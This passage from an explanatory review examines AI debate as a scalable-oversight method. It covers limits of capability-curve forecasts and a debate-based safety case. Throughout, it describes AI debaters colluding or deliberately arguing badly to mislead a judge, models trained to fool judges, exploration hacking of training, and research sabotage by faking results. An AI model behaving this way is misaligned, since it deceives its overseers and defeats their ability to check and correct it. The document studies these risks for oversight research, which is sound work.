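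The forecasts assume that the lines stay straight. This is a particular problem for the debaters' flat line, because debaters may still be on the lower plateau, with too little ability to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time against every debater scoring up to 1400, and that above 1400 debaters gain one point against the judge for each point of general ability. The judge would then be right only 29% of the time against debaters at 1700, but an experiment that stopped at 1377 would not detect any decline.

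Judges' ratings may not follow a straight line either. If debate helps only judges above a capability floor, as Elasky and colleagues suggest, a line fitted to capable judges would give the wrong accuracy for weak ones.

The Elo formula also allows accuracy to fall to zero as the debaters' lead over the judge grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* instead assumes that a judge with no skill picks between the two answers at random, so accuracy falls only to 50%. Which model is right depends on whether a weak judge guesses or has a predictable weakness that a deceiver can exploit.

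Engels and colleagues explicitly set aside debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge. Without competition, there is no longer a reason to expect a flat line. If the debater with the right answer deliberately argues badly enough to lose a 150-point advantage, a judge that was right 70% of the time is reduced to guessing, although neither AI has become more capable. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that AIs that are already misaligned could easily collude. They hope to start training before the AIs are inclined to do so, but a curve that plots accuracy against ability can't show when that inclination will appear.

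Training creates a similar difficulty. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive rather than training them to, because many were proprietary and couldn't be trained. In training experiments, models learned to fool a particular judge within a few dozen to a few hundred steps. Such a model becomes a much better adversary with little change in general capability (the horizontal axis), so its rating would be well above the line fitted to untrained models.

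None of the 2026 studies discussed here refits the curves with newer models. Researchers could fairly easily check whether the old curves predict the results of models released since the original experiments, which have more general ability than any the team used. Gao's team tested its formula for selection in a similar way. A successful prediction would make extrapolating further more credible, but it couldn't rule out a bend just beyond the newest model.

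### What a forecast for superhuman systems would need

Another approach is to argue from what training rewards instead of extending a curve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper and is then reset.

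The developer trains this AI through debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues on the AI's real work.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim is about training, and a fitted curve for untrained models provides almost no evidence for it. Buhl and colleagues say that the returns from training should have levelled off, but this isn't enough, since they can level off at a strategy that is far from the best. Guan and Hou's failed attempt with small models is a reminder that training can miss a good strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues show this mathematically by constructing problems on which two opposing debaters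 can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

A capable AI might also interfere with its own training by never trying certain strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose both debaters know a counterargument that would expose a certain kind of lie. If neither ever uses it, the judge can't reward it, and training will look finished while the lie still works. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably had no such weakness. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap in the argument.

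The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has people judge them all. The developer must show that a single debate reaches nearly the same answer as this process, and that the process itself is usually right. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first part. To deal with them, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the following month. The second part fails if good reasons can't always be put into a step-by-step argument. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that a project is unpromising without being able to prove it.

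Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training and worry about systematic ones, such as biases that a debater can exploit. The worst cases of Lechner and colleagues suggest that even a few wrong verdicts could do more damage than Buhl and colleagues expect. In practice, the judge would be a model imitating people, so the developer must limit both the people's systematic errors and those introduced by the imitation. The developer can measure both in trial debates on questions with known answers, but a judge that does well in mathematics may have different weaknesses on questions that nobody can check.

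The fourth claim depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI takes 1,000 actions before it is reset, and effective sabotage requires at least five bad ones. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, five or more will occur in about 0.4% of runs. At an error rate of 1%, they will occur in about 97%. A forecast of a judge's average accuracy to within several percentage points is therefore far too imprecise for this purpose. A deceptive AI would also choose when to err, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible.

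One proposal is to train a separate checker and hold several debates about whether the final paper contains false claims. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently has a 70% chance of catching a false claim, all five debates in a set of five will miss it about once in 400 attempts. But if the paper exploits a weakness that affects the judge in every debate, the extra debates add no protection.

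Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. They also limit it to uses in which a few mistakes can't cause great harm, and to systems that are superhuman but not extremely so. The argument assumes that the AI can't manipulate how training changes it, but a far more capable system might be able to. If a single bad action could be disastrous, the developer couldn't wait for further training to correct a mistake, and would need separate evidence that an AI that behaves well in training won't act differently in use.
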